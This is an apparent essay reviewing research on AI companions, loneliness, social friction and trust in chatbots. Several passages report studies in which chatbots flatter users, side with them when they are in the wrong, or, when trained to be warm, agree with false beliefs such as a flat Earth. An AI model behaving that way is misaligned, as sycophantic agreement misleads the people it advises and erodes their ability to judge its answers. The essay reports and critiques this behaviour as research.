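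The Reddit data can't show that Replika made friendships feel more demanding. Aalto University calls the research one of the first causal studies of its kind, but Yuan and colleagues say in the paper that it cannot establish true causality. Interviewees often turned to an AI companion when they were lonely, grieving or recovering from a break-up. If a Reddit user's relationship ended a week before they joined a Replika forum, matching them with someone who had been similar over the previous year would not remove the effect of the break-up.

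The dates are also a problem, because the researchers divided the two years at a person's first post in a Replika forum, and the person may have been using Replika for months by then. The second year's posts also seem to include those in the Replika forums, where people naturally write about relationships and loneliness, while the first year's posts by definition include none. Some of the change in language could therefore reflect where people were posting.

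### Is the effort worth it?

Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, thinks that some of the difficulty of dealing with people is good for us. She made this case in "In defense of social friction", a 2026 commentary in *Science*. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, she says that friction with other people feels bad "but we learn from it". When a friend gets irritated with you, you learn that you have been selfish and behave better next time. A chatbot that always takes your side gives you false feedback, and the more of it you get, the less you know about how to get on with people.

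Her commentary accompanied a study by Cheng et al. (2026), who found that AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did when asked for personal advice. According to Scientific American, they also gave 11 models stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Most human readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. In experiments with more than 2,400 people, those who got sycophantic replies were less willing to apologise and more convinced that they were right.

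In one type of experiment, the other AI was told to criticise the user politely, so the difference could come partly from criticism making people more willing to apologise, and not only from flattery making them less willing. Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral AI for comparison and found no extra blame and no loss of perspective-taking after one conversation. The two studies did not measure identical outcomes, but together they are weak evidence that challenging people may do more good than affirming them does harm. That would support Perry's view that friction teaches people something, and would mean that a chatbot could provide some of that friction.

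In *Against frictionless AI*, Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026) make a similar argument and try to answer the objection that it would also condemn washing machines. They say a washing machine removes only tedious work, while AI can also remove difficulties that people benefit from. In friendships, these include having to compromise, listening when you would rather talk, and turning up when it is inconvenient. They also see loneliness as useful because, like hunger, it pushes people to do something about it.

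Zohar and colleagues accept that a moderate amount of friction is best, but the research they cite for this is about effort and meaning in tasks, so it doesn't show how much friction is good for a friendship. They also accept that it would be cruel to deny an AI companion to an 85-year-old widow who has no family or friends, and so no human friction to lose.

The strongest reply to Perry, which goes further than these exceptions, is that a lot of the friction between people teaches them nothing. Friends misunderstand, interrupt, lose their temper or don't care very much, and some families ridicule anyone who admits to being upset. A woman whose husband sneers at her worries may learn from a chatbot what a patient answer is like, and stop putting up with the sneering. Most people would say it is good that her standard for care has risen.

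I think this reply succeeds against a defence of friction in general, but not against a defence of honest criticism. A friend who says "you owe her an apology" is looking after your interests at some risk to the friendship, and that is a good example of care. It would be a loss if people came to see it as a failure of support. The satisfaction ratings in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial don't show whether someone has become less tolerant of honest criticism or less tolerant of contempt.

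Age probably matters too. Zohar and colleagues worry more about adolescents, who are still learning to make friends and find partners, than about older people who have already learned how to handle disagreement. The trial enrolled only adults, so it provides no evidence about adolescents, the group for which Perry's argument seems most persuasive.

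## What happens to loneliness and social life over weeks and months?

If chatbots had made people much harder to please, the effect should eventually appear in their social lives. A woman who comes to find her sister a poor listener, for example, will probably call her less often and may end up lonelier.

PsyPost describes loneliness as the distress of finding one's relationships insufficient or lacking in closeness. Someone can therefore become lonelier by seeing less of other people or by wanting more from them. Only the second would be a change in standards, so the most useful studies record both how lonely people feel and how much time they spend with others.

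### When researchers assign the chatbot

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day. Over 21 days, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, measured with questions about belonging and satisfaction with one's social life. But only 155 people finished, and a study of that size would probably miss any difference much smaller than 0.45 standard deviations.

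Replika users who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it had a greater impact on their relationships (a correlation of 0.52), and they tended to rate that impact more positively. But how humanlike they found it had no clear link with their social health scores. Some participants also attributed mental states to the word games, and those who did so more reported a greater social impact from the games (a correlation of 0.33). Some people may be more inclined to say that things affect them.

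The one difference between the groups was that Replika users agreed more strongly, after one week and again after two, that they wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now" (1.95 against 1.46 out of 5 after the first week). The difference was gone by day 21. Perhaps the daily chats reminded people of company they lacked. If so, they wanted company more, but that doesn't mean they had become harder to please.

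In the much larger ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, neither the assigned topic nor the choice of text or voice significantly affected loneliness or social life. Every group used ChatGPT, so this doesn't rule out an effect of ChatGPT itself. Shi and colleagues' finding about willingness to confide in AI comes from the same trial, so the two papers aren't independent evidence. Together, they suggest that within a month people can change whom they say they would confide in without a detectable change in their social lives.

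*Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot with a person and a journal, which the ChatGPT trial did not do. For two weeks, 296 first-semester university students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive bot called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. According to 404 Media, loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a person and about 2% among those who chatted with Sam. Chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than writing in the journal did.

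Students did feel better right after talking to Sam. This may explain why *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found that a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as interacting with a person. That study measured relief after each conversation over a week, and feeling better after each conversation may not make people less lonely over a month.

Sam doesn't seem to have been less effective against loneliness because it was cold. SmarterArticles (2026), in *No Better Than a Notebook*, reports that Sam expressed more empathy than the students did, but that students were much more likely to offer support back when their partner was human. Reassuring a nervous classmate lets a student be useful to someone. The classmates also had the advantage of first meeting briefly in person, as Petrova (2026) notes in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, and a texting partner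 on the same campus can become someone to have lunch with.

The students were also not very lonely to begin with. In UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, the researchers say the study doesn't show that chatbots harm people, and that more isolated groups might respond differently. PsyPost describes a study more favourable to chatbots, in which loneliness fell more among students who used Replika than among those who relied on standard psychological support activities.

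A much larger French trial had the opposite result. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked one group to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The AI group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group, and ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that the AI group spent less time with friends and family, even though they found the conversations pleasant.

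The trial's size may explain why it found harm where Guingrich and Graziano found nothing. Its registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), estimated an 80% chance of detecting an effect of just 0.06 standard deviations. The trial also compared personal AI conversations with ordinary life, which the ChatGPT trial couldn't do.

Neither the ChatGPT trial nor the French trial had a group that wrote in a diary or talked to another person instead of using AI. Fréget told Osmonbekov that AI conversations may reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving people less inclined to go out, but a diary might do the same. People in the AI group also saw less of others, which could explain their extra loneliness without any rise in standards.

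### When people choose for themselves

Participants in the ChatGPT trial could talk for longer than the required five minutes. Those who chose to use it more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. The extra use may not have caused those outcomes, because the researchers assigned the topics and voices but participants chose how much longer to talk, and lonely people have more reason to keep talking.

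Lonely people seem to be overrepresented among those who use AI for company. In a survey by the French research centre CRÉDOC, 40% of people who used AI this way said they always or often felt alone, compared with 18% of everyone else. The survey doesn't show whether the loneliness or the AI use came first.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. The results depended on the measure of loneliness. With a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots tended to become lonelier later. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later fall in connection.

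Both results could be right. Answers to a single question may change quickly after a bad few weeks, while scores on a broad measure may take more than a year to change. But Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution. A break-up or a move to a new city could make someone both lonelier and fonder of chatbots. Folk told 404 Media that the pattern would fit a trade-off in which "you talk to AI instead of a person". That would be a change in how people spend their time, but neither loneliness measure can show whether they also came to expect more of the people they did see.

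Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively, used them more for companionship, or told them more about themselves spent less time with others in person. People who spent less time with others reported lower well-being.

Zhang and colleagues' figures suggest that reduced in-person contact explains less of the link between chatbot use and lower well-being than they claim. They say it "mainly explained" the link, but the part that ran through in-person contact was about −0.02 in standardised units, while −0.05 to −0.06 remained after allowing for it, though the remainder wasn't statistically significant. The researchers also measured in-person contact only at the second survey, so people may have turned to chatbots because they were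 already seeing less of their friends.

The results on self-disclosure are similarly hard to interpret. An earlier survey by the same group, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, found that among people who used chatbots for companionship, those who disclosed more had lower well-being. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) presents this as a reason to be cautious about relying on a companion for support. It might be, but the low well-being may also have come first, since people in serious trouble have more to disclose.

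In the follow-up, people who used chatbots more intensively at the start later confided in them more and used them more for company, but those who confided more at the start did not go on to use them significantly more intensively. This fits the idea that people drift into emotional use, although the participants had already signed up to a platform built around characters.

Even if researchers could correct perfectly for earlier loneliness, assigned and self-chosen use might still have different effects. A participant who has to chat for ten minutes a day can do it whenever it suits her, perhaps instead of scrolling through her phone. Someone who opens ChatGPT after an argument at work might otherwise have called her sister. Trials that assign short daily sessions can easily miss conversations that replace talking to a person. Surveys of people who choose to use chatbots include those conversations,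 but their results also reflect whatever had already made these people lonely.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, avoided part of this problem by starting with people who already used AI by choice and randomly taking it away. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. They assigned 306 to go without for two weeks and 319 for one day. They gave the comparison group a day without AI to reduce dropout and make people less likely to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

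A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Of the people in the two-week group who finished, 81% kept to the rules throughout.

Few of these people used ChatGPT mainly for company. 84% used it most often for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations. The table shows how the two-week group changed relative to the one-day group, in standard deviations.

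| Outcome | Two weeks without AI, compared with one day | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No (p = 0.053) |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | No |
| Loneliness two weeks after the study | −0.16 | Yes |

The effect on loneliness was small. If the groups had started out equally lonely, a randomly chosen person from the two-week group would have ended up less lonely than one from the one-day group about 53% of the time. Going without AI had no significant effect on people's emotional state or broader well-being.

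The evidence for more social contact is somewhat stronger, because the increase also appeared in short daily surveys. People in the two-week group reported interacting with more people per day, and the gap widened over time. They didn't spend significantly more time socialising on average, but that gap grew too.

The exact figures warrant caution. Zhao and colleagues planned the study to detect effects of 0.3 or more, so an effect of 0.10 was close to the limit of what they could find. They also used all the surveys in the main analysis, although their registered plan was to use only the first and last. An analysis closer to the plan gave estimates of similar size.

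Dropout is a bigger concern, because 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. The two-week group had more reason to stay, since they could earn an $80 bonus for going without AI, while the one-day group could earn only $5.71. If the people who left the one-day group had busier social lives than those who stayed, the results would make AI use look lonelier than it is. The results were similar after weighting for dropout, but weighting can correct only for measured differences.

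Participants also knew how long they had given up AI, and those who went without it for two weeks may have been looking for benefits. The payment could also have cheered people up, but then their emotional state should have improved. OpenAI helped pay the participants through a research grant but had no role in the design or analysis.

The lower loneliness two weeks later is harder to explain. People in the two-week group said they were still using AI less, but the ChatGPT records that 326 participants shared showed no significant difference in use between the groups. Perhaps the extra contact had begun to sustain itself, as when someone who asks a colleague for help one week is invited to lunch the next. But only 442 people answered the later survey, so dropout could have affected this result more.

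### Asking a person instead

Zhao and colleagues considered two ways that practical uses of AI might affect a person's social life. AI could save people time that they might then spend with friends, or it could reduce their contact with others by taking over tasks that used to involve other people. If the saved time had mattered most, people who lost access to AI should have worked longer or seen less of their friends, but they did neither.

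AI can displace human contact even when people don't use it for company. Suppose a man would once have called his mother for a recipe, and she would have asked about his new job. ChatGPT gives him the recipe faster, and the conversation about the job doesn't happen. His opinion of his mother hasn't changed, and he may not notice that they talk less. Participants described asking relatives for recipes and brainstorming with colleagues when they couldn't use AI.

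It is less clear how much of the effect came from requests like these. When the researchers asked the two-week group how their social interactions had changed, 7.7% of the answers explicitly mentioned going to people for help or company they would otherwise have got from AI. That is about 20 people if everyone who finished the study answered. More (18.8%) described seeking out contact in general, 9.2% mentioned free time or fewer distractions, and 8.5% said they felt more present or genuine in conversation. Another 42.3% reported little or no change.

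The 7.7% figure could be too low, since few people would remember asking a colleague how to fix a spreadsheet. But the researchers analysed these answers only for the two-week group, so it is hard to know how many people would have reported a better social life after any ordinary two weeks in early summer.

How much time people had spent on AI each day made no difference to how losing it affected their loneliness, but loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. This fits displacement of requests better than displacement of time. If the hours mattered most, the heaviest daily users should have benefited most, whereas someone who has asked ChatGPT first for three years may have lost the habit of asking anyone else. But long-standing users may also differ from newer ones in age, job or temperament, and the researchers couldn't randomly assign account age.

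Displacement could also add to path dependence among people who never meant to confide in AI. A man who asks AI about recipes instead of calling his mother has fewer occasions to mention to her that he is worried about work.

### More contact or easier to please?

Of all the outcomes in these studies, satisfaction with other people comes closest to measuring what people require of a friend. Hours with friends and dinners alone measure how people spend their time, and mood after a chat measures how they feel. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people given a sycophantic AI were slightly less satisfied with their social interactions than people given a neutral one, although they spent as much time with others. In the deactivation experiment, people without AI may have become slightly more satisfied, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

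The people who gave up AI may have become more satisfied because their social lives improved, rather than because their standards fell. They had more contact and felt better supported, and those who were more present in conversation may have received warmer responses. So although the two results look like opposites, they don't establish that AI raises people's standards and that giving it up lowers them again.

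Still, the experiment is evidence against a large and lasting rise in standards among ordinary users. If years of using ChatGPT had led people to expect endless patience, taking it away should have lowered their satisfaction, at least for a while, because only their friends would have been left to meet that expectation. On average, their satisfaction did not fall. Either their standards had not risen much, or they dropped back within two weeks.

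This argument applies less well to people who use AI for company. Someone who mostly asks ChatGPT to tidy up emails has little reason to compare it with a friend, and people who wouldn't give it up for $40 a week weren't in the study. A similar experiment with committed Replika users would be a harder test, especially if they also rated the same reply from a friend before and after the break. More generous ratings after the break would be evidence that using an AI companion had raised their standards.

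## Does trust in AI track its reliability, and does it affect trust in people?

A woman who tells ChatGPT about her arguments at work may feel understood and still get bad advice. Whether she should trust the advice depends on how often such advice turns out well, and she could easily trust it too much or too little.

Engineers had to deal with people trusting machines too much or too little long before chatbots. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew didn't step in when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Lee and See also mention operators in paper mills who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Encouraging everyone to trust machines more would have helped the mill operators but not the ship's crew, who already trusted theirs too much.

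Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's capabilities. Overtrust exceeds those capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. People can rely on AI without trusting it. *Why we believe chatbots* (Jaidka and Cai, 2026) cites a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, in which two thirds used AI regularly but fewer than half were willing to trust it.

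### Telling good advice from bad

Suppose an AI advises someone on 100 cases and is right in 80. The user follows its advice in 76 of those 80 cases and in 16 of the 20 where it is wrong. Reliance is high, at 92 cases out of 100, but this total doesn't show whether the user can tell good advice from bad.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) uses measures that do. Participants answer a question alone, see the AI's advice, and then decide whether to switch. For the user above, the results would be:

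| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice when it was right | 76 ÷ 80 | 0.95 |
| Followed the advice when it was wrong | 16 ÷ 20 | 0.80 |
| Rejected the advice when it was wrong | 4 ÷ 20 | 0.20 |
| Appropriate reliance ratio | 0.95 ÷ 0.80 | 1.19 |

A ratio of 1 would mean that the user followed wrong advice as readily as right advice, and 1.19 is not much better. The user gets 76 cases right by following the AI and at most four more by rejecting its mistakes. That makes at most 80, which they would also get by following every piece of advice. If they instead rejected 16 of the 20 mistakes, the ratio would be 4.75 and they could get up to 92 right.

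A person's overall reliance on an AI can match its accuracy even if they don't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. If an AI is right 80% of the time, someone who followed 80 of 100 pieces of its advice at random would look perfectly calibrated. But on average they would follow 64 of the 80 right answers and 16 of the 20 wrong ones, so the ratio between the rates at which they follow right and wrong advice would be 1. For this reason, Lee and See distinguish calibration from resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. They also discuss specificity, or whether trust attaches to a particular function. For example, someone might rely on ChatGPT for recipes but not for guesses about their brother's motives.

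All of these measures need a known correct answer, and most requests for personal advice don't have one. If ChatGPT tells the woman not to apologise to a colleague, she may never find out whether an apology would have ended the argument. Researchers can use other people's judgments instead, as Cheng et al. did with the Reddit stories, but those judgments can also be wrong. Most of the evidence on calibration therefore comes from factual questions, although many people also trust chatbots on other kinds of questions.

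### Who checks the answers?

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual multiple-choice questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each, three of them right and three wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further, search the web or consult another AI.

People who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. Each standard deviation of additional trust multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.7 in the first case and about 0.7 in the second. We'd expect this if trusting people tend to follow a chatbot whatever its answer. Trust made no clear difference to accuracy over all six questions, but only because the researchers made the chatbot wrong half the time. If a chatbot were usually right, trusting it would help more often, and trusting people might never learn which answers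 to doubt.

Whether people checked an answer seemed to depend more on the person than on the answer. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for every question and 63 for none, and people were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one. They visited ordinary websites more when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but their judgment of difficulty wasn't a good guide to when it was wrong. Outside the laboratory, people may check even less. Jaidka and Cai cite a study that tracked the browsing of 900 American adults, who clicked on a source cited in an AI summary in only 1% of the visits where they saw such a summary.

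### Why warmth can mislead

Among people, warmth is a useful cue to goodwill. Psychologists who study first impressions find that people judge others mainly on warmth, which suggests whether someone means to help or harm, and competence, which suggests whether they can. Warmth can mislead, since some swindlers are charming. But a sister would find it hard to fake concern for twenty years, and a friend who sounds worried about you is usually more likely to help than one who doesn't.

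A developer can change a chatbot's manner without giving it any goodwill. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) suggests thinking of chatbots as highly skilled salespeople whose objectives come from the organisation that deploys them. The comparison is a little unfair to developers who want their chatbots to give good advice, but a chatbot's friendliness, like a salesperson's, is very weak evidence that its advice is good.

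Training a chatbot to be warm can make it less reliable. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot replies from 1,617 real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style while keeping their meaning and facts the same. They trained five language models on the rewritten replies, then tested the original and warm models on questions with known answers, covering trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

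The warm models made more mistakes, especially when the user sounded sad or had already stated a wrong answer.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |
| The question and admiration for or deference to the AI | 5.2 |

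In one of the paper's examples, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model sympathises and agrees. A tactful friend might also avoid arguing with someone who is upset, but probably wouldn't agree that the Earth is flat.

To check that the warmth was responsible, and not the extra training, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These cold models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest did worse on general knowledge. A developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem.

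The paper's abstract describes error rates 10 to 30 points higher, well above the average increase of 7.4 points on plain questions. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may combine warmth and accuracy better. Instructing models to be warm, without retraining them, had smaller and less consistent effects. The researchers don't claim that every way of making a model warm would reduce its accuracy, and they suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. Still, the steering trial by Kirk and colleagues, which used a quite different method, also found that a warmer model was more sycophantic.

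### Do people fall for it?

Yazan and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's warmth affects what people believe by giving some participants a version that used emojis and friendly language. These participants' odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice those of participants who used a neutral version. The paper presents this as overreliance, but warmth increased agreement with right answers by almost as much, and that result narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth also did not clearly lower participants' accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. It seems to have made people more likely to agree with the chatbot in general, without necessarily making them worse at spotting its mistakes. That would still do harm if the warmer chatbot also made more mistakes, as the retrained models did.

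How much people say they trust a chatbot depends much more on its competence than on its warmth. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,000 exchanges between 115 people and a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.0. For about half the participants, they varied the chatbot's warmth and competence. For the rest, they varied its cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling).

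| Change from minimal to maximal | Effect on trust (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Competence | +2.3 |
| Warmth | +0.6 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.5 |
| Affective empathy | No clear effect |

Warmth had a much larger effect on how human the chatbot seemed (+1.3), while competence had no clear effect. People can apparently find a chatbot humanlike without trusting it much more.

This is only partly reassuring. Participants compared a capable chatbot with one the researchers had instructed to seem incapable, but the mistakes that matter most in practice come from chatbots that sound capable and are wrong. Most participants were also around 20, and a student asking about biology has less reason to want comfort than someone whose marriage is ending. Another experiment, *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses*, found that empathic replies clearly raised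 trust in medical chatbots, so empathy may matter more when people are thinking about their health.

Fanny Lalot and Anna-Marie Bertram of the University of Basel examined benevolence and integrity separately. They showed people sample conversations with a fictional chatbot called Conversea and asked them to imagine using it. Kern (2025) reports in *Conversing with chatbots* that competence and integrity mattered most for trust, while benevolence mattered less when the other two were present. People found a version that used their names and referred to earlier conversations kinder and more competent, but they did not trust it significantly more overall.

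Participants only imagined the conversations, so the study shows what people think they would value. In real conversations, they may find it harder to notice when integrity is missing. Lalot told Kern that a chatbot shouldn't lie to people or endorse everything they say. But someone who is sure that her colleague started an argument may take a chatbot's agreement as a sign of honesty, because it matches what she already believes. In the last study of the sycophancy research, over half the participants chose to continue with the sycophantic AI, though some of them surely didn't want to be misled.

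Warning people that an AI is sycophantic may do little to reduce its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) measured people's trust in a chatbot, how right they felt in a conflict, and whether they meant to apologise or make amends. As its title indicates, the labels changed how people saw the AI but not how it influenced them. Measuring only trust would have made the labels look more useful than they were.

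### Does trust change with use?

People usually learn whom to trust from experience, but what they learn from using a chatbot can depend on how they use it. Ho, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, asked 52 people recruited at a Singapore university to chat with ChatGPT as a friend for at least five minutes every evening for five days. The participants also wrote a journal for five evenings, and the researchers randomly chose which task came first.

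Participants rated the technology as more empathic after the week of chatting than after the week of journaling (d = 0.74), but they trusted it about equally after both (d = 0.08). The trust questions were largely about reliability, including whether people could count on the AI to be correct. People don't learn much about ChatGPT's accuracy from a pleasant week with it, so it was reasonable for participants' trust not to rise.

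But a study of 52 people could easily miss a small effect on trust. The researchers also didn't measure anyone's attitudes beforehand, so the results only compare one week with another. The empathy ratings may have been higher partly because people had talked to ChatGPT that week.

Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, had 254 Americans investigate whether a chatbot gave problematic or unfair answers. Over 551 conversations, participants often failed to find the problems they expected. On average, they came to see the chatbot as more trustworthy, whether or not they had found problems.

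Some increase in trust makes sense for people who found nothing. Suppose a man thinks there is a 50% chance that a chatbot has a serious bias, and that if it does, his questions have a 50% chance of exposing it. If he finds nothing, he should lower his estimate to 33%. But if his questions have only a 10% chance of exposing a bias, he should lower it only to 47%. The researchers conclude that ordinary users often have sensible worries about AI but aren't well equipped to expose the problems themselves. If so, finding nothing may have reassured many people too much.

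The increase in trust among people who did find problems is harder to justify. They may have expected worse, or they may have been impressed by how useful the chatbot was at everything else, in which case their trust didn't distinguish very well between tasks. Participants who trusted the chatbot more at the start also flagged fewer problems, so a trusting person may collect less evidence against the chatbot and have little reason to become more cautious.

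*From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), another small study, is weaker evidence of the same rise because its before and after ratings measured trust in different things. Its 60 participants rated their trust in AI generally at 3.57 out of 5 before using a chatbot, and their trust in that particular chatbot at 3.85 afterwards. Someone could trust that chatbot more than AI in general without having changed her mind about either.

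### From machines to other people

Using AI might change how much people trust each other by first changing their general outlook, but the evidence from brief contact suggests that people don't generalise that far. *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 220 people in April 2023, when many had hardly used a chatbot. Those who had a short conversation with one became less afraid of it and more realistic about its abilities. They also became less afraid of AI in familiar areas such as medicine, but not in more abstract ones, and they were no more hopeful about what AI could do for society.

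If one conversation doesn't change people's view of AI as a whole, it probably doesn't change their trust in their neighbours. But this is weak evidence about the effects of years of daily use, and the researchers measured attitudes to AI, not to people.

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, came closer to testing an effect on people. They put participants in groups of three with a computer-controlled fourth player, and told some groups it was a human and others it was an AI. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players. A player got back only 0.375 tokens for each token contributed, so individuals earned the most by keeping everything, while the group earned the most if everyone gave everything.

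The 236 people in the analysis gave an average of only 0.4 tokens more or less in one kind of group than in the other, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than five. Each participant then chose once whether to cooperate with or exploit another member of their group. People who had been in a group with an "AI" were about as likely to cooperate as the others, so there was no sign that this had made them less cooperative.

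The follow-up decision is more relevant, but the evidence from it is weaker. With about 120 people in each condition, the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The partner came from the same group, so some people in the AI condition may have thought they were playing the AI. The study also lasted only about 17 minutes, and participants saw only the group's total contribution, which made it hard to notice what the AI was doing. Someone who watches an AI keep all its tokens round after round might react quite differently.

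Surveys of general trust in people cover much longer periods, but they can't easily isolate the effect of AI. The General Social Survey has asked Americans since 1972 whether most people can be trusted. The share saying yes fell from about 46% that year to about 34% in 2018, before ChatGPT existed, so the same causes could explain a further fall now. Trials that assign AI use at random could separate its effect from those causes, but the month-long trials described earlier mainly measured loneliness, mood and social contact. None of the studies described here isolates the effect of AI use on general trust in people.

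### When someone lets an AI decide

AI can affect trust between people more directly when one of them uses it to deal with the other. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues had 2,905 people play five economic games in pairs. ChatGPT sometimes made one player's decision, but that player still received the money, so treating the AI badly meant treating a person badly.

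In the trust game, one player decides whether to pass money to a partner, who then decides how much to send back. People were less willing to take this risk when ChatGPT would decide for the partner, and they cooperated less in other games too.

| Decision | Partner decided | ChatGPT decided for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the partner with money | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperated when they could gain by exploiting the partner (Prisoner's Dilemma) | 56% | 49% |
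| Cooperated when it paid off only if both did (Stag Hunt) | 76% | 70% |
| Made the most common choice when both had to match | 69% | 60% |

People with more experience of ChatGPT did not react significantly better to it, and neither did those who knew that the AI was following their partner's stated preferences. This makes it less likely that unfamiliarity with the technology alone explains the reaction.

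The study's design may have widened the gap. Participants made one decision for a human partner and another for ChatGPT, which may have encouraged them to think the answers should differ. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, pooled 146 studies and found no clear overall difference between trust in artificial and human partners, but people were less generous and less morally engaged with artificial ones. Dvorak and colleagues' participants likewise said they cared less about equality when an AI was deciding for the other person, even though a person would still get the money.

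Participants trusted less when they knew ChatGPT was making the decisions than when a person was. The results don't show that AI makes people less trusting afterwards, which is quite different from the assimilation effect Kim and McGill found.

Surprisingly, when participants couldn't tell whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, they trusted and cooperated about as much as they did with a known human. They did so even though they expected many partners to hand the decision to ChatGPT, and 41% of decisions were in fact handed over. So the possibility of AI did not make them suspicious of everyone. But this result also gives people a reason to hide their use of AI. Players handed over slightly fewer decisions (38%) when their partner would know, perhaps because they expected to be treated worse. The woman who gets ChatGPT to write her apology to a colleague may also expect worse treatment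 if the colleague finds out.

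## Can a machine care or be trusted, or must the words change?

Psychologists can measure how much people trust a chatbot without settling whether "trust" is the right word. Some philosophers think that people who say they trust ChatGPT, or that it cares about them, are making a mistake. Others think these people are reasonably extending the words to a new kind of thing.

Suppose a widow talks to a chatbot every night before bed. It asks about her day, remembers that her husband grew tomatoes, and notices when she has skipped dinner. It doesn't flatter her or try to keep her talking, and after a few months she is sleeping better. She tells her daughter that she trusts it and that it cares about her. The comfort is good, so the only dispute is whether "trust" and "care" are the right words.

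### Betrayal and disappointment

The argument about trust usually starts from the distinction between trust and reliance that Annette Baier drew in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, Baier writes, they might have felt disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them, because they were relying only on his habits. Trusting someone means depending on her goodwill and accepting that she could harm you, while not expecting that she will.

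People can also rely on motives that have little to do with goodwill. Shoppers may count on a shopkeeper to keep poisoned food off the shelves because he cares about his profits, and may also trust that he wants them to be safe. Baier's description of confiding in a friend is closer to the widow's evenings. Someone who tells a friend her troubles trusts the friend to listen and keep them private, but that trust usually doesn't extend to fixing them without asking. Within those limits, the friend has to use her own judgment.

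The widow also lets the chatbot decide what to say. If an update wiped its memory and one night it asked her who her husband was, she would be hurt. But the chatbot can betray her only if it is the kind of thing that could have goodwill or ill will towards her. An actual clock could have neither, so it could not have betrayed Kant's neighbours.

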